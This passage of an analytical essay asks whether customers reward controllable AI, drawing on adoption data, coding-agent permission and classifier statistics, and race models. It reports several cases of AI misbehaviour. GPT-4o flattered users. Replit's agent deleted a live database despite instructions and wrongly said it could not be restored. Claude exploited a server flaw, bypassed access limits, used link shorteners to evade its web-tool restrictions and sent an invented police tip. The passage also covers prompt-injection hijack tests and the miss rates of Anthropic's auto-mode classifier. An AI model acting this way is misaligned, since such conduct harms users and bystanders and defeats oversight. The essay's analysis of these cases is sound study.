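Tuning made far more difference than size. The gap between 4% and 3% is about one answer, and Hoscilowicz warns against reading much into differences of a few points. The study therefore provides no evidence that the more capable models in this family are harder to steer, and only weak evidence that they are easier to steer. Even the larger version is tiny by 2026 standards.

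The tuned models were also the easiest to steer towards bad behaviour. A vendor wants a model that follows its rules and resists users who try to break them, but the same training can make the model more responsive to both the vendor's instructions and those users' instructions. A steerable model can still be unpredictable. In the tests by Rabanser and colleagues, reliability improved much less than accuracy.

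### How much control people want

People might like InstructGPT because its answers are useful, while caring very little about control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) tested the desire for control more directly in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. They asked 288 people to predict how 20 real high-school students had ranked on a maths test, and paid them up to $5 for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model, which they knew was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. Some could use the model's forecasts only unchanged, while others could adjust them within limits. A second experiment, with 816 people online, varied how far participants could adjust each forecast.

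| Experiment | Changes allowed | Share who chose the model |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | None | 32% |
| Laboratory | Overrule 10 of the 20 forecasts | 73% |
| Laboratory | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 76% |
| Online | None | 47% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 10 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 5 percentiles | 71% |
| Online | Adjust each by up to 2 percentiles | 68% |

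People wanted some control over the forecasts but hardly cared how much. Nearly as many chose to use the forecasts when they could adjust them by 2 percentiles as when they could adjust them by 10, even though a 2-percentile adjustment can't do much about an average error of 17.5. Those limited to 2 percentiles changed the forecasts by only 1.33 on average.

This nearly symbolic control still helped the participants, because it persuaded them to use a model that forecast better than they did. In the final round of a third experiment, people who relied on their own judgement missed by 24.5 percentiles on average. Those who could adjust the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles missed by 17.9, and those who could change them freely missed by 20.3. The participants chose their own method in that round, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

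In the same experiment, giving people control made them more willing to give it up later. After a first round, 30% of those who had been able to adjust the model chose to use it without adjustments in the second, compared with 12% of those who had to use its forecasts unchanged in the first. This may be partly because the people who could adjust the model also saw how badly they did themselves. Still, a vendor could conclude that it should offer a few settings early on and expect customers to stop using them.

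*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the basic comparison with 180 people and found that 74% chose a model they could adjust and 51% chose one they couldn't. Showing people how the model worked made no significant difference (64% against 60%). This is discouraging for a vendor that hopes to compete by making its system easier to understand.

Nobody in these experiments had to pay for the option to adjust the forecasts, and a formula that predicts test scores is very different from a chatbot. The desire for control may also not be specific to machines. Dietvorst and colleagues found that the option to adjust forecasts increased people's willingness to use them by about as much when they came from another person as when they came from the model.

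### What businesses bought in 2026

Anthropic, which has advertised safety and controllability more than its rivals, now has more business customers than OpenAI by at least one measure. Ramp, an American company that handles corporate cards and invoices, tracks which AI companies its customers pay. Axios' *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in workplace AI adoption* (2026) reported that Anthropic took the lead in April, when 34.4% of businesses paid it and 32.3% paid OpenAI. *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* (Kharazian, 2026) reported that the shares had risen to 44.8% and 40.6% by October.

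Anthropic's lead in revenue seems to be larger. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of the year, and *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives $16.8 billion for the third quarter alone. OpenAI took in about $10 billion that quarter, more than half of it from businesses, according to the newsletter *AI to ROI News & Analysis* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026).

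Ramp's customers are mostly American, and The Decoder's *Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in B2B adoption for the first time* points out that the index counts who pays, not how much they use or spend. In October, 56.8% of Ramp's businesses paid for AI, but Benaich (2026), in *AI adoption in 2026*, notes that nearly nine in ten respondents to a McKinsey survey said their organisations used it regularly. Kharazian, in *Anthropic's breakout month*, found that 16% of businesses paid both Anthropic and OpenAI at the start of 2026, twice the share of a year earlier, perhaps because engineers and sales teams prefer different models.

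It would strongly support the counterclaim if these businesses chose Anthropic because its models are more controllable, but most of the money comes from programming. Engineering teams accounted for 72% of the AI spending that Ramp could assign to a department in October. Just 1% of businesses supply 80% of OpenAI and Anthropic's revenue from Ramp's customers. Rijo reports that people who use Claude's enterprise plan for work other than coding spend less than $75 a month on average.

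Capability and reliability are hard to separate in programming, because a model whose code works more often is both more capable and more reliable. An engineering manager who picks that model may never have thought about safety. Programmers can also run the code to see whether it works, so they notice some errors faster than a lawyer would notice an invented citation. A preference for reliable code may therefore not carry over to other work.

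Anthropic's results through the year suggest that capability mattered more than reputation. Mowshowitz puts third-quarter revenue growth at 45%, which together with the half-year figure implies revenue of about $4.7 billion in the first quarter and $11.6 billion in the second. Growth therefore fell from nearly 150% in the second quarter to 45% in the third. He blames the slowdown largely on Anthropic's models losing ground to competitors, especially OpenAI's Astra. Anthropic was still advertising safety. The figures don't prove that he is right, because growth also tends to slow as a company gets larger, and some people blame the summer holidays.

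Businesses also kept signing up for Claude despite its unreliable service. Ramp's *Anthropic beats OpenAI on business adoption*, which covers the April figures, described frequent outages in the preceding weeks.

### The reasons buyers and sellers give

When Anthropic applied to list its shares, it gave its own account of why businesses buy Claude. The cover of its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's unusual legal structure as consistent with its commitment to AI safety. Anthropic also told investors that it builds Claude to follow written rules about safety and honesty, according to Rijo, and that its newest model had cut the cost of a task by about 40%. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would be willing to sacrifice for safety. One would expect this if the company thinks investors like safety as a product feature but dislike it as an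 expense.

Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* reports that some businesses told Ramp they were making cheaper models the default for all staff because these models still performed well. The businesses could be wrong about performance, since rare errors take a long time to show up. But they weren't paying extra for the best model, let alone for extra reliability.

Reliability might well be worth paying for. The median business spent $16.32 per employee on AI in October. If a more reliable assistant saved each employee 20 minutes a month of fixing mistakes, that time would be worth about $17 at $50 an hour, more than the entire AI bill. But a buyer can see the price at once and may need months to find out which assistant saves that time.

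Customer service will be a useful test of whether companies pay for reliability. Its share of the spending Ramp could classify rose from 0.8% in June to 13.3% in October, and Kharazian expects these departments to favour cheap, fast models. Such models save the company money on every answer, while a customer who gets a wrong answer usually bears most of the loss, as Air Canada's passenger would have done if he hadn't gone to a tribunal.

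Most AI spending still pays for work that people direct. Stevens (2026), in *No sign of autonomous AI in spending data*, infers this from the sharp fall in business use at weekends, when agents working on their own would carry on. But people may be directing the work because agents can't yet do it alone, so human direction isn't good evidence that businesses want control.

The adoption figures show that a developer with a reputation for caution can compete. Anthropic took the lead in Ramp's index weeks after the Pentagon labelled it a supply chain risk for refusing to drop two restrictions. Its caution evidently didn't drive most businesses away, but there is hardly any evidence that they paid more because of it.

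### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's main model, and had to withdraw the update even though users liked it. The update had made the model markedly more sycophantic, meaning that it flattered or agreed with users at the expense of accuracy. OpenAI admits in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

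OpenAI thinks several changes combined to cause this. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Suppose 100 people show an assistant their business plans, of which 40 are good and 60 are bad. An honest assistant might get a thumbs-up from 36 of the people with good plans and 15 of those with bad ones, or 51 in all. An assistant that praises every plan might get the same 36 plus 45 from people with bad plans, or 81. Training on those ratings teaches the model to praise bad plans. The people who followed its advice will find out months later, too late for their ratings to reflect it.

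OpenAI's usual checks did not stop the update. The new model did well on automated tests, but none of them measured sycophancy. A small group of users tried the model and seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers thought it felt slightly off, but OpenAI overruled them because it gave more weight to this evidence of customer demand.

The update reached all users on 25 April, and OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. The company says early usage data and user feedback prompted the withdrawal. It was also getting a lot of bad press, and Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, had heard from several journalists who wanted to cover the story. So customers did punish flattery once it became ridiculous, but a model that flattered them a little less might have passed the same trial and stayed in use. OpenAI now says it will block a launch over problems like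 this even when users in a trial like the model, so it no longer trusts short-term demand as a guide.

That August OpenAI launched GPT-5, which it advertised as less sycophantic, and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT's menu. Many users demanded the old model back, and within days OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers. The restored model did not include the April update, which OpenAI had withdrawn months earlier, but many users had missed GPT-4o's warmth and compared losing it to losing a friend.

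Some of these users had built their work or writing habits around GPT-4o, which disappeared overnight. They wanted not just flattery but a product that would behave tomorrow as it did today, which is a reasonable demand. Businesses have the same worry, and Anthropic's prospectus lists the retirement of older models among the risks. But the episode shows that a vendor can lose goodwill by making its assistant less agreeable, even if the new one is more accurate.

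### Grok in July 2025

Grok's failure was worse, but its maker, xAI, seems to have suffered less for it. On 8 July 2025 the chatbot praised Hitler and posted antisemitic remarks in reply to users of X. Musk said Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts and too eager to please. xAI blamed instructions that told Grok to match the tone of the posts it was answering and keep its replies engaging, and said the underlying model was not at fault.

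If this explanation is right, Grok was highly steerable. It followed its instructions and went along with the users who were provoking it, much as InstructGPT produced more toxic text than GPT-3 when told to be toxic. Some of those users presumably got what they wanted, but the posts insulted people who had not asked Grok for anything.

On 14 July the Pentagon announced agreements worth up to $200 million each with four AI developers, including xAI. Officials must have done most of the work on these before the posts appeared, so the award doesn't show that they approved of the incident. The military was also buying access to xAI's models, not a bot with X's instructions. But the department didn't delay the announcement despite six days of terrible publicity. It later cut off Anthropic because Claude might refuse a lawful order, yet it was willing to sign up xAI just after xAI's model had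 been far too compliant.

In October 2026, 6.3% of Ramp's businesses paid SpaceXAI, which now sells Grok, up 2.2 percentage points in a month. Kharazian credits a good coding product, a popular agent and a lot of computing power. The share is still small, and some businesses may have stayed away because of the posts, but the growth suggests that a capable product can win customers little more than a year after a serious failure.

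### Pleasing users, obeying them and protecting others

If a novelist asks an assistant for harsh criticism and gets praise, the assistant is pleasant but hasn't done what she asked. If she asks for a vicious post about her neighbour and gets one, the assistant has obeyed her, but the neighbour suffers. An assistant that refuses to write the post protects the neighbour, but the novelist may find the refusal irritating and switch to another assistant.

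Training from human feedback doesn't distinguish between these, because a rating shows only that somebody liked an answer. Ouyang and colleagues pointed out that even OpenAI's customers and the people who use those customers' products may want different things. For example, a company that builds an app on a language model may want people to spend as much time in the app as possible, which may not be what those people want.

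Employers that buy assistants for their staff have more reason than individual subscribers to pay for one that disagrees with its users, provided they can tell it apart from one that is merely unpleasant. If an assistant praises a salesman's bad forecast, the salesman may be pleased, but his employer loses money when the orders don't come in. Employers bear most of the harm from their own bad decisions, so the borne share is close to 1.

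The vendor has almost no commercial incentive to prevent harm to the neighbour, because she never bought the assistant and can't take her business elsewhere. Unless a court or regulator makes somebody pay for the harm, her protection depends on whether the vendor would rather lose the novelist as a customer than let the assistant write the post.

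## Coding agents: how much supervision users keep

A coding agent can do harm directly, whereas an assistant's bad answer usually does harm only if somebody acts on it. The agent edits a company's files, runs commands and sometimes changes the live systems that customers use. Programmers can check each step or let the agent run. Checking takes their own time, so their habits are good evidence of how much supervision people keep when it slows them down.

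The basic check is the permission prompt. Before the agent changes a file or runs a command, the software shows the user the proposed action and waits for a yes or no. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* says that Claude Code, the company's coding agent, originally did this by default for every file write and shell command (a typed instruction to the computer's operating system). It also acknowledges that these prompts prevent users from starting a large task and walking away.

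Approving prompts takes time. Users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. If a user answers 200 prompts in a four-hour day and takes ten seconds on each, they spend 33 minutes on approvals. The agent also sits idle if a prompt appears while the user is at lunch.

### From approving every command to approving none

Most users who tire of permission prompts start by approving some commands in advance. They click "don't ask again" or write an allow rule, a setting that lets the agent run a certain kind of command without asking. A rule for a code formatter is fairly harmless, but one that allows any Python command approves nearly everything, because a Python script can delete files or send them to a stranger. The last step is to bypass the prompts altogether.

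By June 2026, nearly half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written an allow rule for shell commands, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Users started 25% of interactive sessions with all prompts bypassed. In Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineering manager at the healthcare company Garner Health complains about having to maintain a careful list of rules by hand.

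Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) shows that more experienced users let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often. Users with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. The software asked for approval by default, so some users may have taken a while to find the setting they wanted. People who disliked the agent presumably gave up long before their 750th session. Even among the most experienced users, more than half of sessions kept at least some manual approval.

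A user's approval of an agent's action may not mean much. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of prompts, and by August 2026 Anthropic put the figure at 97%.

### Whether users are still watching

Anthropic thinks that as users gain experience, they stop approving each action in advance and instead watch the work and step in when it goes wrong. New users interrupt Claude while it is working in about 5% of turns, and experienced users do so in about 9%. A turn is the work the agent does between a user's request and its next stop. Anthropic therefore advises governments not to require approval of every action, which it thinks would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer.

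Users also seem to read plans closely. They reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual commands. A plan is written in ordinary language and comes before the work starts, so reading it briefly can save much more time later.

The other reading is that supervision is declining. The rise in interruptions is weaker evidence against this than it looks, because users who have switched off approval prompts can stop the agent only by interrupting it, while those who approve every command can also answer no. If a turn contains five prompts and the user rejects 3% of them, the chance of at least one rejection is 14%, higher than the 9% of turns that experienced users interrupt. Experienced users may therefore be intervening less than before, even though they interrupt more often.

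Many interruptions have little to do with safety. In a sample of 500,000, the most common reason was to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%), followed by Claude being slow, stuck or excessive (17%). Some users interrupted because they had enough help to continue on their own. Interrupting also works only if someone is watching. The longest 0.1% of turns lasted more than 45 minutes in January 2026, and few people will watch for that long in case the agent runs a bad command.

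Human involvement also falls as the work gets harder. In data from customers who build their own agents on Claude, Anthropic found some human involvement in 87% of actions on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. Both figures are upper bounds, because the model that classified the actions sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Hard tasks have more steps, so approving every step takes longer, but ideally an agent writing a compiler would get more supervision than one changing a single line.

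A 97% approval rate doesn't show whether users are paying attention, since a perfectly alert user would also approve 97% of commands if 97% were fine. To test alertness directly, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

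The testers weren't working on their own code and had nothing to lose, so programmers with a real database at stake are probably more careful. Anthropic was also announcing a product that removes most prompts. But even if real users caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers did, they would still miss about 60% of them. Mitchell and colleagues' "approval fatigue" seems to be real and severe, as does reviewers' deference to machines in medicine and insurance. The users who switched off their prompts therefore gave up less protection than it seems. It is unknown whether watching the agent protects them better, because the interruption figures don't measure how often users stop something dangerous in time.

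### A classifier in place of the person

Auto mode uses a second AI model, called a classifier, to decide whether an action may go ahead. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. In late October it announced the same for most of its other apps, though large companies could still choose.

According to Anthropic, the agent can always read and search files without approval. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because version control records every change and lets programmers undo it. Nearly everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to the classifier unless the user has a narrow rule that allows it. The classifier's fast first stage makes a yes-or-no decision and errs towards blocking. A slower second stage uses reasoning to review the actions flagged by the first, and allows most of them.

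The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations, which could persuade it to make a bad decision. It has more than 20 rules for what to block, such as deleting cloud storage in bulk or "force-pushing", which overwrites the shared history of a project's code. When an action is blocked, the agent looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user.

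| Anthropic's tests | Cases | Classifier's errors |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary actions in its staff's sessions | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% of harmless actions |
| Real actions that went beyond what staff had asked for | 52 | Allowed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Allowed 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Allowed 11% |

The 17% is the most useful of these figures because it comes from real cases, but there were only 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the action as dangerous but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes an outside test on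 128 ambiguous scenarios in which the miss rate was 81%. Many of the risky changes in that test were made through file edits that the classifier never checked.

Anthropic's engineers concede that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully, but few people do. Among the commands shown to testers, the classifier blocked 800 that testers had approved, and testers blocked six that the classifier allowed.

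Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. It found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3% of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users may keep manual approval for their riskiest work.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar feature called Auto-review, and the two companies now compete partly on this kind of control. Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to try to hijack both agents with malicious instructions hidden in what they read. None of 720 attempts worked on Anthropic's newest models in auto mode, while 5.83% worked on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with Auto-review. Most of that difference seems to come from the models, since attacks on Anthropic's newest models succeeded only 0.09% of the time even with all permission checks bypassed.

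Competition favoured auto mode's classifier in Claude Code largely because it was faster than the human review it replaced. Users on team and enterprise plans who adopted auto mode produced about 25% more finished code changes, though some of that difference may exist because keen users adopted it first. Anthropic now pays for the classifier's computing on these plans, having stopped charging users for it.

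### What a check is worth

The inequality from the opening section explains why a sensible user might review some actions and not others. Control is worthwhile if the user's share of the harm it prevents is greater than the cost of the control and the delay. If a programmer's time is worth $60 an hour and each approval prompt takes 30 seconds, including the interruption, then each prompt costs 50 cents.

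Suppose a coding agent working on files under version control gets one edit in 50 wrong, and finding and undoing each mistake takes five minutes, or $5 of the programmer's time. The average harm is 10 cents per edit. Reviewing each edit first would cost 50 cents and save at most 10 cents, so the programmer should let the edits through and run the tests afterwards.

Now suppose the agent is about to delete old records from a live database that has no backup. It gets this wrong only once in 1,000 times, but a mistake costs $100,000, so the average loss is $100 per command. A five-minute check that catches 80% of mistakes costs $5 and saves $80 on average. The check is well worth it even though the agent is 20 times more reliable at this than at editing.

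| | Edit to a project file | Deletion without a backup |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a mistake | 1 in 50 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Harm from one mistake | $5 | $100,000 |
| Average harm per action | $0.10 | $100 |
| Cost of the check | $0.50 | $5 |
| Saved by the check | At most $0.10 | $80 |

A classifier that stops 89% of the bad deletions leaves $11 of average harm. The same careful check then saves $8.80, which still covers its cost if the delay is cheap. A reflexive click saves far less. Anthropic's testers stopped only six of the 116 commands that the classifier allowed, or about 5%. At that rate, the prompt saves about $0.55, which is roughly what it costs. Anthropic likewise tells users to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, even in auto mode.

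Restricting review to irreversible actions would save a lot of time. Anthropic estimates that 0.8% of the actions taken by its customers' agents are irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. Spending 30 seconds on a prompt for each of 1,000 actions takes more than eight hours, while carefully reviewing only the eight irreversible ones for five minutes each takes 40 minutes. But someone has to recognise those eight first, and a command can look routine to a user who doesn't know that the database has no backup.

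This assumes that the programmer bears the whole loss. If the data belong to an employer and the programmer would bear only a fiftieth of the harm, through a bad week or a lost bonus, the careful check costs the programmer $5 and is worth only $1.60 to them. The employer should still want the check, which is a good reason for companies to fix these settings centrally, as Claude Code allows.

### Why severe errors are easy to underestimate

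Users learn how far to trust an agent mostly from actions that could never have done much harm. When 0.8% of an agent's actions are irreversible, a user has to watch about 62,500 actions to see 500 irreversible ones. If one in 1,000 irreversible actions goes wrong, there is a 61% chance that all 500 will go well. Most people would be confident in the agent after that much successful work, but nearly all of their evidence would come from edits and tests.

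Suppose this user puts the chance of a bad deletion at one in 100,000 when it is one in 1,000. The user correctly calculates from that estimate that the five-minute check saves only 80 cents, and drops it. Seeing the agent improve makes the underestimate worse, because the improvement is easiest to see in common tasks.

Permission prompts don't help much, because a destructive command looks the same in them as the last 50 harmless ones. Some users therefore learn about these rare errors only when one happens to them, and other companies learn about them from news reports.

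### What Replit and Amazon changed

In July 2025 the software investor Jason Lemkin was building an app with Replit's coding agent when it deleted his live database, which held records on more than 1,000 companies. He had repeatedly told it not to change anything without permission. The agent then told him that he couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and succeeded.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, apologised and announced that the company would automatically separate development databases from live ones. He also promised a mode in which the agent could plan and discuss changes without making any. Neither measure requires users to approve more commands. Separating the databases makes mistakes less harmful, because an agent that wipes a development database leaves the live data intact, and this protection works even when the user is tired.

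The Financial Times reported in March 2026 that Amazon had gone back to human review after a series of outages, telling junior and mid-level engineers to get a senior engineer's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed how large a part AI had played in the outages. A retailer loses sales while its site is down, so it bears a large share of the harm from a bad change, and the inequality predicts that such a company will pay for control. But senior engineers are expensive reviewers, and if the changes come quickly enough, they may start approving them as automatically as other users approve prompts.

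### Reading the finished code

Programmers who stop approving commands often still read the finished code before it goes into the product. At Google, AI generates 75% of new code and human developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written*. This is still full human review, and it takes less attention than approving each command because the reviewer reads one change instead of the many commands that produced it.

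Boonstra (2026), an engineer at Google Cloud, writes that the bottleneck has moved from writing code to reviewing and integrating it. She noticed this when she had to deal with an enormous change to her own team's agent. By the reasoning of Amdahl's law, the pressure to cut human time should now be strongest in reviewing and integrating code.

Even at Google, which builds its own models, people are still involved in AI research and development. The company's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) found that AI was automating some parts of the work, but found no significant end-to-end acceleration. People may have remained involved more because the agents couldn't yet do the work alone than because Google wanted to keep it in human hands.

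### Claude on real websites

Two months after making auto mode the default, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which describes four kinds of behaviour. Claude exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it shouldn't have, got around restrictions on data that required an access token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits on its own web tool. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state and local government agencies. According to Rijo's *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (2026), Claude also sent the police a tip that it had invented.

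*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reported that Anthropic suspended live web access for all its internal evaluations, even though it judged the real-world impact minimal. This is a stricter control than a reviewer or a classifier, since an agent without a connection can't send anything to a real website. Anthropic also gave up fairly little, because it can run many tests on simulated sites. It would give up far more by removing web access from the product, because customers pay for agents that can use the web.

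The link-shortening is a particular concern for auto mode. When the classifier blocks an action, the software tells Claude to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. That depends on Claude stopping when it meets a restriction, and in these cases it tried to get around some of them.

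## The race between frontier AI developers

A customer who loses a database to a coding agent can change vendors the same day. If a frontier developer lost control of a much more capable system, the harm might reach people in every country, most of whom wouldn't be its customers and so couldn't punish it by leaving. Developers also expect whoever builds such a system first to earn an enormous amount. In the inequality from the opening section, the borne share s is then very small and the cost of delay d very large, so a developer that considers only its own profits has little reason to pay for control. Researchers have modeled this situation and reached quite different conclusions.

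### Trading safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and µ, and each team chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1 (here s means safety, not the borne share). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. Its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team scores 1 if it succeeds, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival succeeds, where e measures the enmity between teams. When e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

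Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. A small cut in safety, ε, raises a team's chance of winning by ε/µ, however many rivals it has. Winning is worth se more than losing to a rival, so the team gains εse/µ from the cut. The cut also raises the chance of disaster by ε if the team wins. Each team wins one time in n, so it loses ε/n from this added risk. Every team chooses the level of safety at which the gain and loss are equal, s = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

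When µ and the enmity e both equal 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 80% with five. Each team is less likely to win in a larger field, so it has less to lose by being reckless. Halving the enmity eliminates the risk with two teams and cuts it to 60% with five.

Knowing more about rivals can make the race more dangerous. With two teams, the risk rises from 50% to 67% if both know each other's capabilities, because a leader with a close rival has to give up safety to stay ahead. Frontier developers probably have partial knowledge of each other's capabilities, since they publish benchmark scores for the models they sell but withhold stronger ones.

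*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) studies firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do a wide range of intellectual work at least as well as people. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed and catastrophe becomes more likely. Above a critical number of firms, they all keep racing even though each expects AGI to do it more harm than good. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a firm that drops out would still suffer from a catastrophe caused by a rival, so it may as well stay in and hope to win.

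Limiting computing power, a popular proposal, could therefore backfire in a market with few firms, where extra resources can make the race safer because each firm spends some of them on safety. When the number of firms exceeds the critical number, extra resources make the race more dangerous.

### How much a shared rule would help

Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, tried to separate the incentive to be first from the incentive to ignore harm to others. Three developers race from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, and each chooses how much of its computing power to put into research. If they race freely, they take 18 months and run a 75% risk of catastrophe. Gan took both figures from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, so they are assumptions and not results. The results concern what happens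 when the incentives change:

| Incentives | Length of the race | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Developers race freely | 18 months | 75% |
| Each counts all the harm its own research could do to the three developers | 37 months | 33% |
| Being first earns nothing extra | 55 months | 12% |
| One rule sets the pace that suits all three | 69 months | 6% |

When the three developers race freely, each has a borne share of one third, meaning that it bears a third of the loss its own research may cause the group. Raising the share to 1 cuts the risk by more than half, even if there is still a prize to win. But Gan counts only the developers' own losses. If a catastrophe would also kill people outside the companies, the true borne share is close to zero, and even the pace that suits all three developers may be too fast for everyone else.

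Which incentive matters more depends on how dangerous the race is. When Gan assumes a 75% risk, the prize accounts for about two thirds of the gap between free racing and the common rule, averaged over the two possible orders of removing the incentives. When Gan assumes a 25% risk, the prize accounts for less than half of the gap, and the common rule still cuts the risk to about 4%.

If only one developer adopts the slow pace, its two rivals slow down somewhat, and the risk falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction that a rule for all three would achieve. Bueno de Mesquita and his co-authors are more hopeful about such commitments because they expect competitors to slow down in response, provided the commitment is credible.

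In some models, racing isn't inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), a disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. The firms race if the danger is low and hold back until safety research catches up if it is high enough. At intermediate levels of danger, either outcome can last. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a LessWrong post, argues similarly that if the loser's AI could also cause a catastrophe, pausing can be the only stable outcome over a range of high risks. These results are encouraging only if executives agree that the risk is high, since one who thinks it is low will want to race.

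The counterclaim relies on customers rewarding control, which the race models mostly leave out. The model by Armstrong and his co-authors has no customers. Gan's model has customers, but their payments don't affect what the developers are trying to maximise. These models therefore show how badly things may go if customers don't reward control, or if the prize for being first is so large that current sales hardly matter, but they can't show that customers actually fail to reward control.

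### When competition serves the user

*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the customer and reaches a much more optimistic result. In one example, a doctor chooses treatments using AI models supplied by drug companies, each of which wants patients to get better but also wants to sell its own drugs. None of the models is well aligned with the doctor, but one company's extra sale is another's lost sale, so their biases cancel out when averaged.

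Collina and colleagues assume that some weighted average of the providers' goals matches the user's to within a small error ε, and that the user tests every model and then picks the one that serves her best. They proved that in any stable outcome she loses at most 2ε compared with using a perfectly aligned model. If ε is 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, she loses at most 0.1.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an outcome is stable, but the user is doing worse than she would with a perfectly aligned model. Switching to that model would raise the weighted average of the providers' payoffs as well as her own, so at least one provider would be better off. That provider would gain by offering the aligned model, and the user would choose it, so the original outcome wasn't stable.

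To test whether the condition is realistic, Collina and colleagues had a language model score 1,000 ethical scenarios and treated its scores as the user's values. They then reworded its instructions 100 times to imitate 100 imperfect attempts at alignment. The best weighted combination of the 100 had about 52% less error than the best single one. This is promising, but rewordings of one instruction tend to scatter around the right answer, whereas different companies' models may share a bias. For example, if every provider profits from sycophancy, no weighted average of their models will remove the bias toward it.

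Collina and colleagues also assume that the user can evaluate the models before choosing, and they admit that real users may not be able to use the models as well as the theory requires. Their theory includes no reward for being first. It also excludes harm to people outside the conversation, so a model that perfectly served a user who wanted to harm his neighbour would count as a success.

### What decides the winner

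A small example shows why the race and the market lead to such different conclusions. Two developers compete for a market worth $100 billion, and each can work carefully or rush. If both make the same choice, each has a 50% chance of winning. A careful winner causes no disaster, but a winner that rushed has a 20% chance of causing one that destroys its prize and does $1 trillion of harm to other people.

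The table gives a developer's expected earnings, in billions of dollars, in two hypothetical cases. In the first, speed matters most, so a developer that rushes beats a careful one 80% of the time. In the second, buyers can see which developer was careful and prefer it, so the careful one wins 80% of the time.

| What decides the winner | The developer's choice | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
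|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Careful | 50 | 20 |
| Speed | Rush | 64 | 40 |
| Buyers who can see care | Careful | 50 | 80 |
| Buyers who can see care | Rush | 16 | 40 |

When speed decides which developer wins, each earns more by rushing, whatever its rival does. Both therefore rush and earn $40 billion each, instead of the $50 billion each would earn if both were careful, and everyone else faces a 20% chance of a trillion-dollar disaster. There is no disaster when buyers can see how careful each developer is, because being careful then earns a developer more regardless of what its rival does.

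In both cases, the developers are equally selfish and ignore the trillion dollars. The result depends entirely on whether the market goes to the developer that finishes first or to the developer that buyers can see was careful. Outsiders are safe in the second case only because buyers happen to want careful developers too.

### Unreleased models at Anthropic and OpenAI

More than two dozen people told Axios in November 2026 that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe the companies can safely release their most powerful internal models. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, reported that these models are far more capable than the public ones and difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some insiders think researchers can fix this, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Employees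 also worried that executives would put profits before safety.

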